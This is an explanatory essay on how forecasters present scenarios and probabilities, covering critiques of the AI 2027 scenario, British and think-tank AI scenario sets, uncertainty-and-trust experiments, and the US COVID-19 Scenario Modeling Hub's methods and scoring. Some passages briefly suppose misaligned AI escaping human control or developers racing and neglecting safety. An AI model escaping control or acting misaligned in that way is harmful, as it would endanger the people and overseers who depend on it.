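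Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read about it. Students who imagined symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. Without details, the claim that AI might escape human control is probably also hard to picture. A detailed story might therefore correct an underestimate or create an overestimate, and the experiments cannot show which, because nobody knows the true probability.

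Experiments on messages about AI have measured people's worry more than their probability estimates. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed people news headlines about AI in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about AI's immediate harms. A headline takes seconds to read, so the result is only a rough guide to the effect of a long story.

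### The charge of inevitability

Huang objected to AI 2027 mainly because it makes its outcome seem inevitable. She argued that the authors' emphasis on accuracy and on their forecasting credentials encourages people, especially those new to the subject, to feel that the future will simply happen to them. The authors did write that they hoped the scenario would not come true, but only in a footnote. The ending depends on a 6–4 committee vote, which leaves almost everyone else with nothing to do. A friend of Huang's who works on AI safety found the story depressing.

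In a conversation with Huang for Reboot, Jessica Dai suggested that the story could have marked each tipping point and explained what a government or company might do there to change the outcome.

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a related charge, that AI companies' constant promises of AGI help make the technology's present course "appear inevitable." A company that sells AI can profit from this impression, whereas Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted readers to help prevent what they described. Huang argued that a story can have the same effect even when it is written with good intentions.

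By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied to her online that he did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted his team had that much influence. He also thought policy recommendations would make more sense once people understood where events were heading by default. Huang believed he underrated his influence, and asked why the team had not waited and published the scenario and the recommendations together.

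In a fuller answer to Sun, he said that the future is a branching tree and that the chance of literally this scenario happening is extremely small. He worried, enough to lose some sleep, that companies would show AI 2027 to investors or use it to justify cutting corners on safety, but he expected them to find other excuses without it. He compared the situation to a bus heading for a cliff, where it would be silly for the passengers to keep quiet for fear that the driver would accelerate.

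This is a good argument for publishing a warning, but it does not address Dai's point about how to write one. The team published its full recommendations with Plan A, fifteen months after AI 2027, and until then most readers had only the forecast. A scenario writer could mark each important decision and print beside it the probability of catastrophe under each choice.

Kokotajlo's other answer was to ask for more scenarios, particularly from optimists. His team held a contest, but it drew only about 15 entries, and he thought most of them were poor. Asking for more scenarios has some experimental support. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that explaining one outcome biased people's judgments less if they also explained a plausible alternative.

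### Several scenarios without probabilities

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers British officials five futures against which to test their policies:

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperform humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Few organizations adopt AI widely, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | The same | Adoption is significant, many people lose their jobs, and security measures struggle |
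| Augmented Growth | Match most humans at most cognitive tasks | Humans stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | The same | AI displaces many workers, and most of the profits go overseas |
| Take-Off | Outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Developers race and neglect safety, and misaligned AI poses severe risks |

The office built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It chose five "critical uncertainties," factors that matter greatly and are hard to predict, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team eliminated the implausible and incoherent ones, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative among the remaining 13. For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote the evidence and added a sixth uncertainty by separating job losses from adoption, since AI could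 spread widely without replacing workers.

The Government Office for Science left likelihoods out of the scope of its report. It argues that when people do not know the range of possible outcomes, more data and calculation cannot settle how likely those outcomes are. Probabilities would also have been awkward to assign because the five scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and the real future may combine parts of several or move from one to another. The office would have had to redefine the scenarios so that they did not overlap before anyone could add up the risk across them.

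The scenarios also assume that the British government does nothing new, so that officials can add a policy and consider what it would change. Other governments do act in the scenarios. Augmented Growth, for example, depends partly on international standards, so officials should not read it as a world in which nobody responds.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five core scenarios with two endings each. The think tank began with 25 factors and kept nine that were as independent as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers.

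The team discarded sets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For instance, it did not expect an arms race between the United States and China unless AI could automate research. It grouped the remaining sets into about ten stories and revised them with comments from 20 experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. The first draft of the arms race story ended in open conflict. In response to the comments, the team added a second ending in which the two countries settle into a long standoff.

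The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but decided not to. It wanted policymakers to appreciate each future and the decisions that lead to it, rather than ask which was most probable.

It did list the assumptions of each scenario, which is a good way to keep the conditions attached to the figure and lets readers see which assumptions they disagree with. In the Plateau scenario, for example, developers run out of high-quality training data, AI agents remain unreliable at long tasks, businesses adopt AI gradually and investors lose enthusiasm.

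Counting how many scenarios end badly is a poor way to estimate the danger, because the Centre left out futures in which powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse. It left them out because it thought misuse mattered more for policy, though it did not think these futures were unlikely.

Some readers will probably infer probabilities from the number of scenarios anyway. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people who divide probability among a list of possibilities lean toward equal shares. A reader who gave the five British scenarios equal shares would put Take-Off at 20%, but would have put it at 25% if the office had merged its two slow scenarios. A minister who can prepare properly for only one or two of the five still has to guess which ones to prepare for.

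### What readers understand by "likely"

Authors who leave out numbers often express probabilities in words. The Government Office for Science writes that by 2030 AI systems will "likely" operate with more autonomy than they do now.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines the probability words in its reports. "Likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "very unlikely" below 10%. In a study across 24 countries, published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public to read sentences from IPCC reports and say what probabilities the words conveyed. The answers were typically closer to 50% than the panel intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Readers came closer to the intended probabilities when the sentence included the numerical range than when they had to consult a separate table of definitions.

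Most estimates of AI catastrophe are well below 50%, so interpreting a verbal probability as closer to 50% than the forecaster meant would usually make the danger sound greater. If a forecaster calls a 5% chance "very unlikely", some readers may think it means 20%. The forecaster could avoid this by printing the 5%.

### The British chart of October 31, 2020

On October 31, 2020, the British government showed the public several scenarios without probabilities, and the highest became the headline. As Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a second lockdown for England, his chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, showed a chart of possible daily COVID-19 deaths over the winter, with curves from different modeling groups. The highest, from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, peaked at more than 4,000 deaths a day in December, compared with a peak of about 1,000 a day in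 the spring.

The curves assumed that the government would take no further measures. Modelers had produced them about three weeks earlier to help the government plan for a bad winter, and the Cambridge group had since lowered its estimates. Carl Heneghan of Oxford University and other critics pointed out that the highest curve implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the beginning of November, when the real number was below 300. Three days after the press conference, Vallance told a parliamentary committee that he had presented the curve as an older scenario for planning, and that he regretted it if this had not come across.

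On November 5 the Office for Statistics Regulation, Britain's statistics watchdog, criticized the government for not consistently publishing the information behind its figures in good time. It said this could confuse the public and undermine confidence in statistics. It did not rule on the quality of the model. The government also corrected another slide from the same press conference, lowering the top of a range for daily deaths in early December from 1,500 to 1,000.

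The lockdown makes it impossible to test the 4,000 peak against what happened in December. The curve's figure for early November can be tested more fairly, because people usually die weeks after infection and October's local restrictions had little time to affect the count. The curve had already failed that test when the government showed it. A prominent date of issue would have prompted viewers to ask whether there was a newer curve.

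### Probabilities by scenario

A forecaster who gives the probability of each scenario, and the probability of catastrophe within it, lets readers substitute their own assumptions. Suppose a reader accepts the invented forecaster's 20% for fast progress without strong safeguards, 5% for fast progress with them and 1% for slow progress, but gives these scenarios probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%. The reader's total is 0.6 × 20% + 0.1 × 5% + 0.3 × 1% = 12.8%, compared with her 7.5%. Both can see that they disagree about how likely each scenario is, not about how dangerous it would be.

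Readers cannot tell from her table how AI would cause the catastrophe, so they cannot judge whether 20% is reasonable. They need at least a short account of the mechanism.

### Toby Ord's case for broad ranges

A forecaster can present a date as a distribution, with a probability for every year. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that any reasonable distribution for the arrival of transformative AI should be broad. Well-informed people disagree by decades, and anyone confident in a narrow range of dates has to assume that equally well-informed people are wrong.

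Many individual experts are also unsure. Kokotajlo is known for forecasting early dates. In 2026, his median date for an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, and his most likely year was 2028, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred.

Ord thinks most people would take "four years" to mean between three and five. That reading would badly misrepresent Kokotajlo, who gives about a 10% chance of arrival within a year and about a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. Ord and the forum commenter who objected to the title of AI 2027 both expect some people to dismiss the whole concern if 2027 passes without incident.

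Dividing a distribution into periods that matter to the audience can make it easier to use. Ord did this with American presidential terms. Kokotajlo's distribution gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later.

If transformative AI arrived in 2028, the president and the leading companies would probably be the same as today. By 2035, other companies might lead, China might make its own advanced chips, and unemployment might have changed how the public feels about AI. A curve over dates shows none of this, so a government planning for the later years also needs scenarios.

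Ord suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters cannot rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. He warns that a broad range does not entitle a minister to pick whichever year they prefer. If a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of a nearby town should not plan as though it won't erupt.

The sentence is short and honest, but readers may interpret its words very differently. "Cannot rule out" could mean 1% or 30%. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, and he could say so just as briefly. One of his readers proposed publishing the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, much as American colleges do with admission test scores. Another thought three numbers would only confuse most people.

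### Whether ranges reduce trust

Some experts avoid giving ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them the public's trust. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only one figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence admitting "some uncertainty" and adding that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. These were their average ratings on seven-point scales:

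| What people read | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a vague sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

People who saw the range noticed the uncertainty, but the small drop in their trust could have been due to chance. The vague sentence reduced trust in both the number and the writers. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, the range did reduce trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, while the vague sentence reduced it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

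Adding only the word "estimated" did not make a number seem less certain. In one experiment, a range of 17,000 to 215,000 reduced trust in the number when readers saw only the range, but not when they also saw the central figure of 116,000. That suggests an AI forecast should give a median along with a broad range, which Ord's sentence does not do. In an experiment on immigration, a subject that divides the British public, people's existing attitudes did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty, and the same may be true of AI.

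The last experiment ran on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a story about unemployment answered a short survey. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% had no detectable effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

All those figures described the present or the recent past, but Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) also tested a projection in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In May 2020 they surveyed 2,309 people in Britain. Some read that about 591 people a day were expected to die of COVID-19 over the coming week, and some of those also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly reduce trust in the number or its source, but a vague sentence again reduced trust in the number.

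In a larger study of 10,519 people in 12 countries, showing a range around a hospitalization rate reduced trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the source. But Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists.

Even the wide ranges in these experiments came from official statistics or from models fitted to data, but Kokotajlo's range of more than 20 years comes largely from his own judgment. Readers might take it as a sign that he is guessing. The experiments also measured trust, not whether people remembered the assumptions behind a number. Still, their results give forecasters little reason to hide a range. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles warns that people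 may feel misled when the media report an uncertain estimate as an absolute.

### A checklist for a figure

Even people who follow a forecast closely can lose track of what it claimed. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone there was a year left, or maybe two. Kokotajlo replied that the reader had overstated his team's confidence. The reader suggested a tracker on the front page showing how the forecast was changing. Sun had earlier wanted a similar tracker on the AI 2027 site, listing each new piece of evidence that had changed the authors' thinking.

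A forecaster can prevent some of this confusion by publishing eight pieces of information with every figure. The invented forecaster's 20% and 7.5% lacked several of them. She had not defined catastrophe or set a deadline, so nobody could have checked either number. The table supplies the missing details, which are also invented.

| Item | The 20% | The 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | The same |
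| Window | By the end of 2050 | The same |
| Response assumption | AI progress is fast and nobody puts strong safeguards in place | The response she expects, including a 40% chance of strong safeguards if progress is fast |
| Statistic | Her probability of catastrophe in one scenario | Her total probability across all scenarios |
| Range | 10–35% | 3–15% |
| Author | Her name, with a note that this is her own judgment and not a model's output | The same |
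| Date of issue | October 1, 2026 | The same |
| What would change it | Evidence about how AI behaves without strong safeguards | The same, plus news about the speed of progress or the adoption of safeguards |

The ranges run from the lowest to the highest values she finds plausible. If the figure were a date, she would state under "statistic" whether it was her mode or her median.

The last row shows which news should affect which number. Suppose several companies adopt strong safeguards, and she moves ten percentage points of probability from fast progress without safeguards to fast progress with them. Her total falls from 7.5% to 6%, but her 20% stays the same because it applies only if the safeguards are missing.

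Eight items will not fit in a headline, but the most important ones fit in a sentence: "AI has a 7.5% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, or 20% if progress is fast and safeguards stay weak." The forecaster should put the 7.5% first so that an editor who cuts the sentence at the comma still prints her actual forecast, rather than the 20% projection without its condition.

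## How epidemiologists build and score scenario projections

When a forecaster publishes a figure with its conditions, others can later check whether the conditions came true and, if so, whether the figure was right. American epidemiologists did this on a large scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. They ran two joint projects and scored both against what happened. One forecast the next few weeks, and the other projected the next several months under stated assumptions.

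### Why there were two hubs

As with Ebola, a small error in the growth rate compounds, so epidemic forecasts go out of date quickly. If one forecaster expects cases to grow 20% a week and another expects 30%, the second forecast is 38% higher after four weeks and eight times as high after 26. By then people may have become more cautious, a new variant of the virus may have appeared, or the government may have changed its rules. *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions* (Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues, 2023) found that such changes make forecasts less accurate.

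In early 2020 officials also had trouble comparing forecasts. *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs* (Loo, Howerton and colleagues, 2023) explains that research teams were modeling different measures under different assumptions, so governments decided on lockdowns without any combined evidence from the models.

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths, and later of hospitalizations, for one to four weeks ahead. More than 120 teams had contributed by April 2023. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluates about 9.7 million of these forecasts. Even at these short horizons, ranges that should have contained the true number of cases 95% of the time did so less than half the time during the growth phases of three large waves.

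The Scenario Modeling Hub started in December 2020, when the first vaccines were arriving and officials had to plan months ahead. Its scenarios assumed different levels of vaccine acceptance, and it asked teams to work out what would follow from each, without trying to predict how many people would accept a vaccine.

| | Forecast Hub | Scenario Modeling Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead | One to four weeks | Three months to two years |
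| Question | What will happen? | What would happen if these assumptions held? |
| Main uncertainties, such as new variants | Each team allows for them in its forecast | The scenarios specify them |
| Typical use | Sending staff and supplies where hospitals will soon need them | Comparing vaccination policies |

### One round, from question to replacement

The Scenario Modeling Hub worked in rounds, each built around a question from health officials. In September 2021, it began its ninth round to help the CDC's vaccine advisory committee decide whether to recommend COVID-19 vaccination for children aged 5 to 11.

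The benefit might depend on whether a new variant appeared, which the committee could not control. The Hub therefore wrote four scenarios, one for each combination of whether children got the vaccine and whether a new variant appeared. Nearly every round used this kind of two-by-two design. Organizers, modelers and officials usually settled the wording over one to three weeks of video calls.

Nine teams then ran their own models, according to *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton et al., 2023). Most of the models teams used over the years were compartmental, meaning they divide the population into groups, such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and calculate how fast people move between them. The Hub gave every team the same scenarios, the same data on past cases and guidance on how well vaccines worked. It left most other choices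 to the teams because it wanted their models to differ.

For each scenario, teams submitted a probability distribution for every outcome in every week, expressed as 23 quantiles. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated chance of not exceeding. If a team's 90% quantile is 5,000 hospitalizations, the team sees a 90% chance of 5,000 or fewer, provided the scenario comes true.

The teams then compared their results on a call. A team that had misread a scenario or learned something from another team could revise its numbers, much as the experts did in the Delphi study of AI risks. The organizers combined the submissions into an ensemble, wrote a report for officials and put everything on a public website. The website's charts showed several ranges by default, and visitors had to choose another view to see the median, so a journalist in a hurry would see a range before a single number.

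The ninth round projected that vaccinating young children would prevent 7–9% of cases, hospitalizations and deaths among people of all ages between November and mid-March, even if no new variant appeared. The committee used this projection as evidence when it recommended the vaccine in November 2021.

By December 25, Omicron accounted for more than half of American infections. The Hub's ninth round had included a hypothetical variant, but not one with Omicron's properties. The Hub had almost finished a tenth round, about how many people would need booster shots to make up for fading immunity, but canceled its release because none of the four scenarios still matched the actual situation. It designed new scenarios from early South African data on Omicron, published the results on December 31, and replaced them 11 days later with a version that used better estimates.

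### How to choose scenarios

Runge, Shea and colleagues, in *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections*, treat a set of scenarios like an experiment. An experimenter changes one or two things, holds the rest fixed and compares the results. What to change depends on the purpose, and they distinguish six:

| Purpose | What the designers vary | Example from the Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Decision making | Two decisions | Should officials put more effort into vaccination or into social distancing? |
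| Value of information | A decision and an uncertainty | Would boosters for all adults still be the better policy if a new variant appeared? |
| Sensitivity analysis | Two uncertainties | Which matters more, how far immunity fades or how fast? |
| Situational awareness | Two uncertainties | How large might the Omicron wave be? |
| Horizon scanning | Two uncertainties, often at extreme values | What if immunity fades and a variant appears that can evade it? |
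| Forecasting | All the important uncertainties, with a probability for each scenario | None |

Runge and colleagues think that combining a decision with an uncertainty is most useful for decision-makers, because it shows whether the best choice depends on something nobody knows yet. The Hub used this combination in six of its first 17 rounds, and each time the preferred policy was the same under both values of the uncertainty. That is reassuring for officials, though it may also mean that the designers picked uncertainties that mattered little to the decision.

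The same factor can be a decision for one reader and an uncertainty for another. The CDC can recommend a vaccine more or less strongly, but a hospital manager can only wait to see how many people take it. A factor can also shift from a decision to an uncertainty over time. Early in 2021 the Hub treated vaccination as something officials could influence, but by May officials seemed resigned to people's choices, and it had become an uncertainty.

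Designers then choose the values. For ordinary planning, Runge and colleagues suggest using the two ends of a range that has an 80–95% chance of containing the true value. Someone looking for surprises would choose more extreme values. Designers can also include a scenario that nobody expects. In its first round, the Hub included a future without vaccines, although manufacturers were already producing them, because officials needed a baseline to see what vaccination would achieve.

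A round quickly becomes unmanageable as it takes on more factors. For its second round, the Hub wanted to vary three policies as well as the Alpha variant, which would have taken 16 scenarios. Instead, it combined the most hopeful versions of all three policies in one package and the most pessimistic in another, which kept the number of scenarios at four. Officials could no longer tell which policy in a package produced the effect, but the teams finished in time.

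Designers could combine four scenarios chosen this way into a forecast only if the scenarios covered the full range of what might happen and each had a probability, as the law of total probability requires. None of the 17 rounds met both conditions, and the Hub never meant them to.

### Combining models that disagree

Even within one scenario, the teams' models could produce widely different projections. An ensemble can preserve or hide those differences, depending on how the organizers combine the projections.

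Suppose model A projects between 1,000 and 2,000 hospital admissions next month, with every number in that range equally likely, and model B projects between 5,000 and 6,000. One way to combine them is to average their quantiles. If Q(p) is the value that admissions have a probability p of not exceeding, then

Q(p) = ½ Q_A(p) + ½ Q_B(p)

Another way is the linear opinion pool, which averages the probabilities. If F(x) is the probability of x admissions or fewer, then

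F(x) = ½ F_A(x) + ½ F_B(x)

The two methods give very different answers:

| | 10% quantile | 90% quantile | Chance of 2,000 or fewer | Chance of 3,000 to 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,100 | 1,900 | 100% | 0% |
| Model B | 5,100 | 5,900 | 0% | 0% |
| Average of quantiles | 3,100 | 3,900 | 0% | 100% |
| Linear opinion pool | 1,200 | 5,800 | 50% | 0% |

Averaging the quantiles puts all of the ensemble's probability between 3,000 and 4,000 admissions, a range to which both models assign no probability. The linear opinion pool gives each model's range a 50% chance and the gap between them no chance. A hospital manager who saw the pool would know to prepare for either model's range.

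Averaging quantiles makes sense if the models are imperfect measurements of the same thing, because their errors partly cancel out. The pool is better suited to models that represent rival ideas about how the epidemic works, one of which may be right. The organizers first took the median of the teams' quantiles, as the Forecast Hub did. They switched to a version of the pool in spring 2021 because they had decided that the teams' models were more like rival ideas.

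One outlying model can make the pooled range too wide to be useful, so the organizers usually trimmed the pool. At each possible value, they dropped the teams' highest and lowest probabilities and averaged the rest. They tended not to trim when few teams took part or when the future looked especially uncertain, because an outlying model was then more likely to be right.

### Scoring a range

The simplest check on a team's ranges is their coverage, the percentage of outcomes that fall inside them. If a team's 95% ranges are well judged, about 95% of outcomes will fall inside them. But a team could get high coverage by always projecting between zero and a billion hospital admissions, so forecasters also need a score that penalizes wide ranges.

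The interval score does this. Let l and u be the lower and upper ends of the range, o the outcome, and α the share of outcomes that should fall outside the range, which is 0.2 for an 80% range. The score is the width plus a penalty for missing:

- u − l, if the outcome is inside the range
- (u − l) + (2/α)(l − o), if the outcome is below it
- (u − l) + (2/α)(o − u), if the outcome is above it

Lower scores are better. The 10% and 90% quantiles in the last example are the ends of an 80% range, for which 2/α is 10, so the score rises by ten points for every admission by which the observed number falls outside the range.

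| | 80% range | Score if 1,500 people are admitted | Score if 3,500 people are admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of quantiles | 3,100–3,900 | 800 + 10 × 1,600 = 16,800 | 800 |
| Linear opinion pool | 1,200–5,800 | 4,600 | 4,600 |

The pool incurs a 4,600-point penalty for its width wherever admissions fall within its range. The narrow range does far better if admissions land in the middle and far worse if model A was right. Choosing between the two models by coin toss would be riskier still. If 1,500 people are admitted, the penalty is 800 for model A and 36,800 for model B, so the coin toss has an average penalty of 18,800.

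The hubs use a version called the weighted interval score. It combines the scores of K ranges, in their case 11, with the distance between the outcome and the median m:

WIS = [½ |o − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

Here ISₖ is the interval score of range k. The result is in the same units as the outcome, so California usually has a larger score than Vermont because it has more patients. To compare models fairly, evaluators divide one model's score by another's for the same weeks and places.

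### Wrong assumptions and poor models

By November 2022 the Scenario Modeling Hub had produced 16 rounds and published 14 of them, leaving out a practice round and the round that Omicron made obsolete. The teams had made nearly 1.8 million projections in all for the country and its states.

A projection can miss because its scenario did not come true or because the model was poor. A standard score combines these errors. Howerton and colleagues tried to separate them by judging the scenarios first and then scoring the models only where the scenarios were close to reality.

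They first checked whether the true value fell between the high and low values the designers had chosen. For example, if two scenarios assumed that 70% and 80% of people would get vaccinated, and 75% did, the scenarios had bracketed the true value. They could check 19 factors this way, and the scenarios bracketed the true value for 14. In Round 16, one of the failures, even the pessimistic scenario assumed that more people would get boosters than actually did.

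The researchers counted the remaining weeks of a round as invalid once a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated caused more than half of infections nationally. This happened in seven of the 14 published rounds, after a median of 16 weeks and an average of 22, which a few long-lived rounds raised. Rounds took about five weeks on average to go from design to publication, which used up part of that time.

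The average of 22 weeks would have been longer if the virus had happened to evolve more slowly, so it isn't the natural lifespan of a scenario. Three variants, Alpha, Delta and Omicron, caused all these failures. From March 2022 the scenarios allowed for a variant that could evade immunity, and the researchers counted those rounds as valid throughout. But they had no data on how well the later variants evaded immunity, so those scenarios could hardly have failed the test.

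For the remaining weeks, the researchers picked the scenario closest to what had happened. In half the rounds they could not choose between two, so they weighted both equally. This left 292 weeks for judging the models. The table compares the ensemble with a typical team, a simple forecast of no change, and the Forecast Hub's forecasts from four weeks earlier. "Error" is the weighted interval score.

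| | Cases | Hospitalizations | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% range | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Outcomes inside the median team's 95% range | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Ensemble's error compared with assuming no change | 46% lower | 39% lower | 58% lower |
| Ensemble's error compared with the four-week forecast | 48% higher | 41% higher | 104% higher |

Combining the models clearly helped. Across 14 rounds with three outcomes each, the ensemble came first in 19 of 42 contests, more often than any single model. It finished in the top three in 39, but that was easier in some rounds because they had only four or five teams.

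Outcomes fell outside the ensemble's 95% range about one time in five, instead of one time in twenty, so the evaluation summary is generous in describing coverage as "near target levels". The individual teams' projections were much more overconfident, and pooling them corrected only part of the problem.

The ensemble was also poor at predicting turning points. It correctly projected whether numbers would rise, fall or stay flat 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. When numbers rose, which is when hospitals most need a warning, it had projected a rise in only 24% of cases. The four-week forecasts got the direction right equally often, even though they were based on more recent data.

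Three periods show why it was worth judging assumptions and models separately:

| Rounds | Assumptions | Projections |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7, summer 2021 | Bracketed how easily Delta spread | Missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, with the worst scores of any period |
| 11 and 12, winter 2021–22 | Bracketed how severe Omicron was and how easily it spread | Followed the wave closely for about three months |
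| 13, spring 2022 | Bracketed how fast immunity faded | Scored poorly, with large disagreements between teams |

All of these rounds looked promising from their assumptions alone. In Round 13, the teams agreed on how long immunity lasted on average and how low it could fall, but small differences in how they modeled the decline led them to project very different epidemics.

Whether an error counts against the scenario or the model depends partly on which assumptions the designers wrote into the scenario. Howerton and colleagues partly attribute the Delta failure to vaccine protection that faded faster than expected and to people becoming less cautious during a quiet early summer. The designers could have made either of these a scenario assumption, but they did not, so the resulting error counts against the models.

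The researchers also tested whether they had chosen the right scenarios and weeks. If they had, the projections they kept should have scored better than those they discarded, but this happened in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a scenario further from reality scored as well or better, so the ensemble's projections were sometimes accurate even though their assumptions were wrong.

They also lacked good data on how well people had followed masking and distancing rules. They chose the scenarios after seeing what happened, which may have made the Hub look better in comparisons with ordinary forecasts. A better test, they suggest, would be to rerun the old models with the real vaccination rates and variants, because any remaining error would then come more clearly from the models.

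Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of a projection's usefulness. The Delta projections scored badly, but they gave officials a correct warning that cases were likely to surge again. And nobody can directly check the claim that vaccinating young children would prevent 7–9% of cases, because there are no data from the same winter without those vaccinations.

### Did COVID-19 forecasting fail?

Some critics had declared COVID-19 forecasting a failure before the Scenario Modeling Hub existed. In June 2020 Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, collected predictions that had gone badly wrong:

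| Prediction | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care beds needed in New York | Up to 40,000 | About 4,900 in use when numbers began to fall |
| Deaths in Georgia in the month after it reopened | Over 23,000 | 896 |
| US deaths a day on June 1, 2020 | About 3,000 | 731 |
| UK deaths from swine flu in 2009 | 3,100–65,000 | 457 |

Ioannidis and colleagues blamed poor early data, coding errors, secrecy about methods and pressure to agree with other experts. Many models also assumed that everyone was equally likely to meet and infect everyone else, which can greatly exaggerate how many people will catch a disease. Most prominent models counted only harm from the virus and ignored harm from lockdowns, such as heart attack patients staying away from hospitals. Ioannidis and colleagues wanted modelers to publish their code and data, give full distributions and keep checking their models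 against results. They thought governments still needed forecasts, and admitted that criticizing a model is much easier than building one.

Modelers replied that the most frightening numbers assumed nobody would act. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* makes this argument and adds that a dire prediction can itself change how people behave. This is a fair defense of projections like Report 9's half a million British deaths. It does not explain the error in the Georgia prediction, which assumed the state would lift its restrictions. The state did lift them, although Georgians may have stayed cautious on their own. The reply also does not explain why some models could not predict the next day's deaths in New York, since people cannot change the course of an epidemic overnight.

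The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, objected to how critics were scoring forecasts. A columnist had attacked the Imperial College epidemiologist Neil Ferguson by comparing the upper ends of his past ranges with the actual deaths. The upper end of a range should nearly always be too high, so the comparison proved nothing. Gelman also thought that Ioannidis and his co-authors had treated the flaws of one weak model, from the University of Washington, as typical of the field. Gelman had helped an Imperial researcher with some modeling, so he was not neutral.

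Gelman pointed out that Ioannidis had made a poor forecast himself in April 2020, when he estimated that COVID-19 would kill fewer than 40,000 Americans that season. By late June it had killed about 116,000. A draft from later that month acknowledged that his forecasts had failed too. It also listed as doubtful a prediction by Ashish Jha of Harvard that American deaths would pass 200,000 in September. Deaths were falling at the time, so Jha looked wrong, but the count passed 200,000 that September.

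Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, disagreed with both sides. *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (International Institute of Forecasters, 2020) explains that he thought it was a mistake to base decisions on single-number forecasts at all. The deadliest epidemics are so much worse than ordinary ones that governments can learn little from an average about what to prepare for. He pointed to the Dutch, who build flood defenses for the highest water they might face rather than the average. Ioannidis and colleagues answered that a long lockdown is more like abandoning the country than building a higher dike, so a government that considers the worst harm the virus could do should also consider the worst harm from a lockdown.

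Later evaluations of short-term forecasts give each side some support. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (2024) reports that about two-thirds of the models on the CDC's list did worse than assuming that cases would stay the same, and that ensembles were no better than other approaches. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, however, reports that ensembles outperformed the rest. The first evaluation measures the percentage error of a single predicted number, while the second scores whole ranges, so only the second could give a model credit for representing its uncertainty accurately.

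The critics were right about many individual models, especially early in the pandemic, but they generalized too far about the field. Most of their examples were single models or single numbers from the first few months. The Scenario Modeling Hub's ensemble was later much more accurate than assuming no change, when its scenarios' assumptions matched what happened. It still gave ranges that were too narrow and missed most of the rises.

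### Influenza and the latest evaluations

The Hub added influenza in August 2022 and completed three rounds by January 2023. The scenarios differed in how well the vaccine worked and how much immunity people still had after two winters with little flu. Teams projected weekly numbers as well as the size and timing of the peak.

Averaging the models' weekly projections can hide a peak. Suppose half the models project 10,000 admissions in one week in December and the other half project the same peak in January. The average for each of those weeks could be little more than 5,000, so a hospital that planned for that average would have too few beds. In later rounds the Hub therefore also asked each team for 100 complete simulated epidemics, which preserve the height of the peak whenever it occurs.

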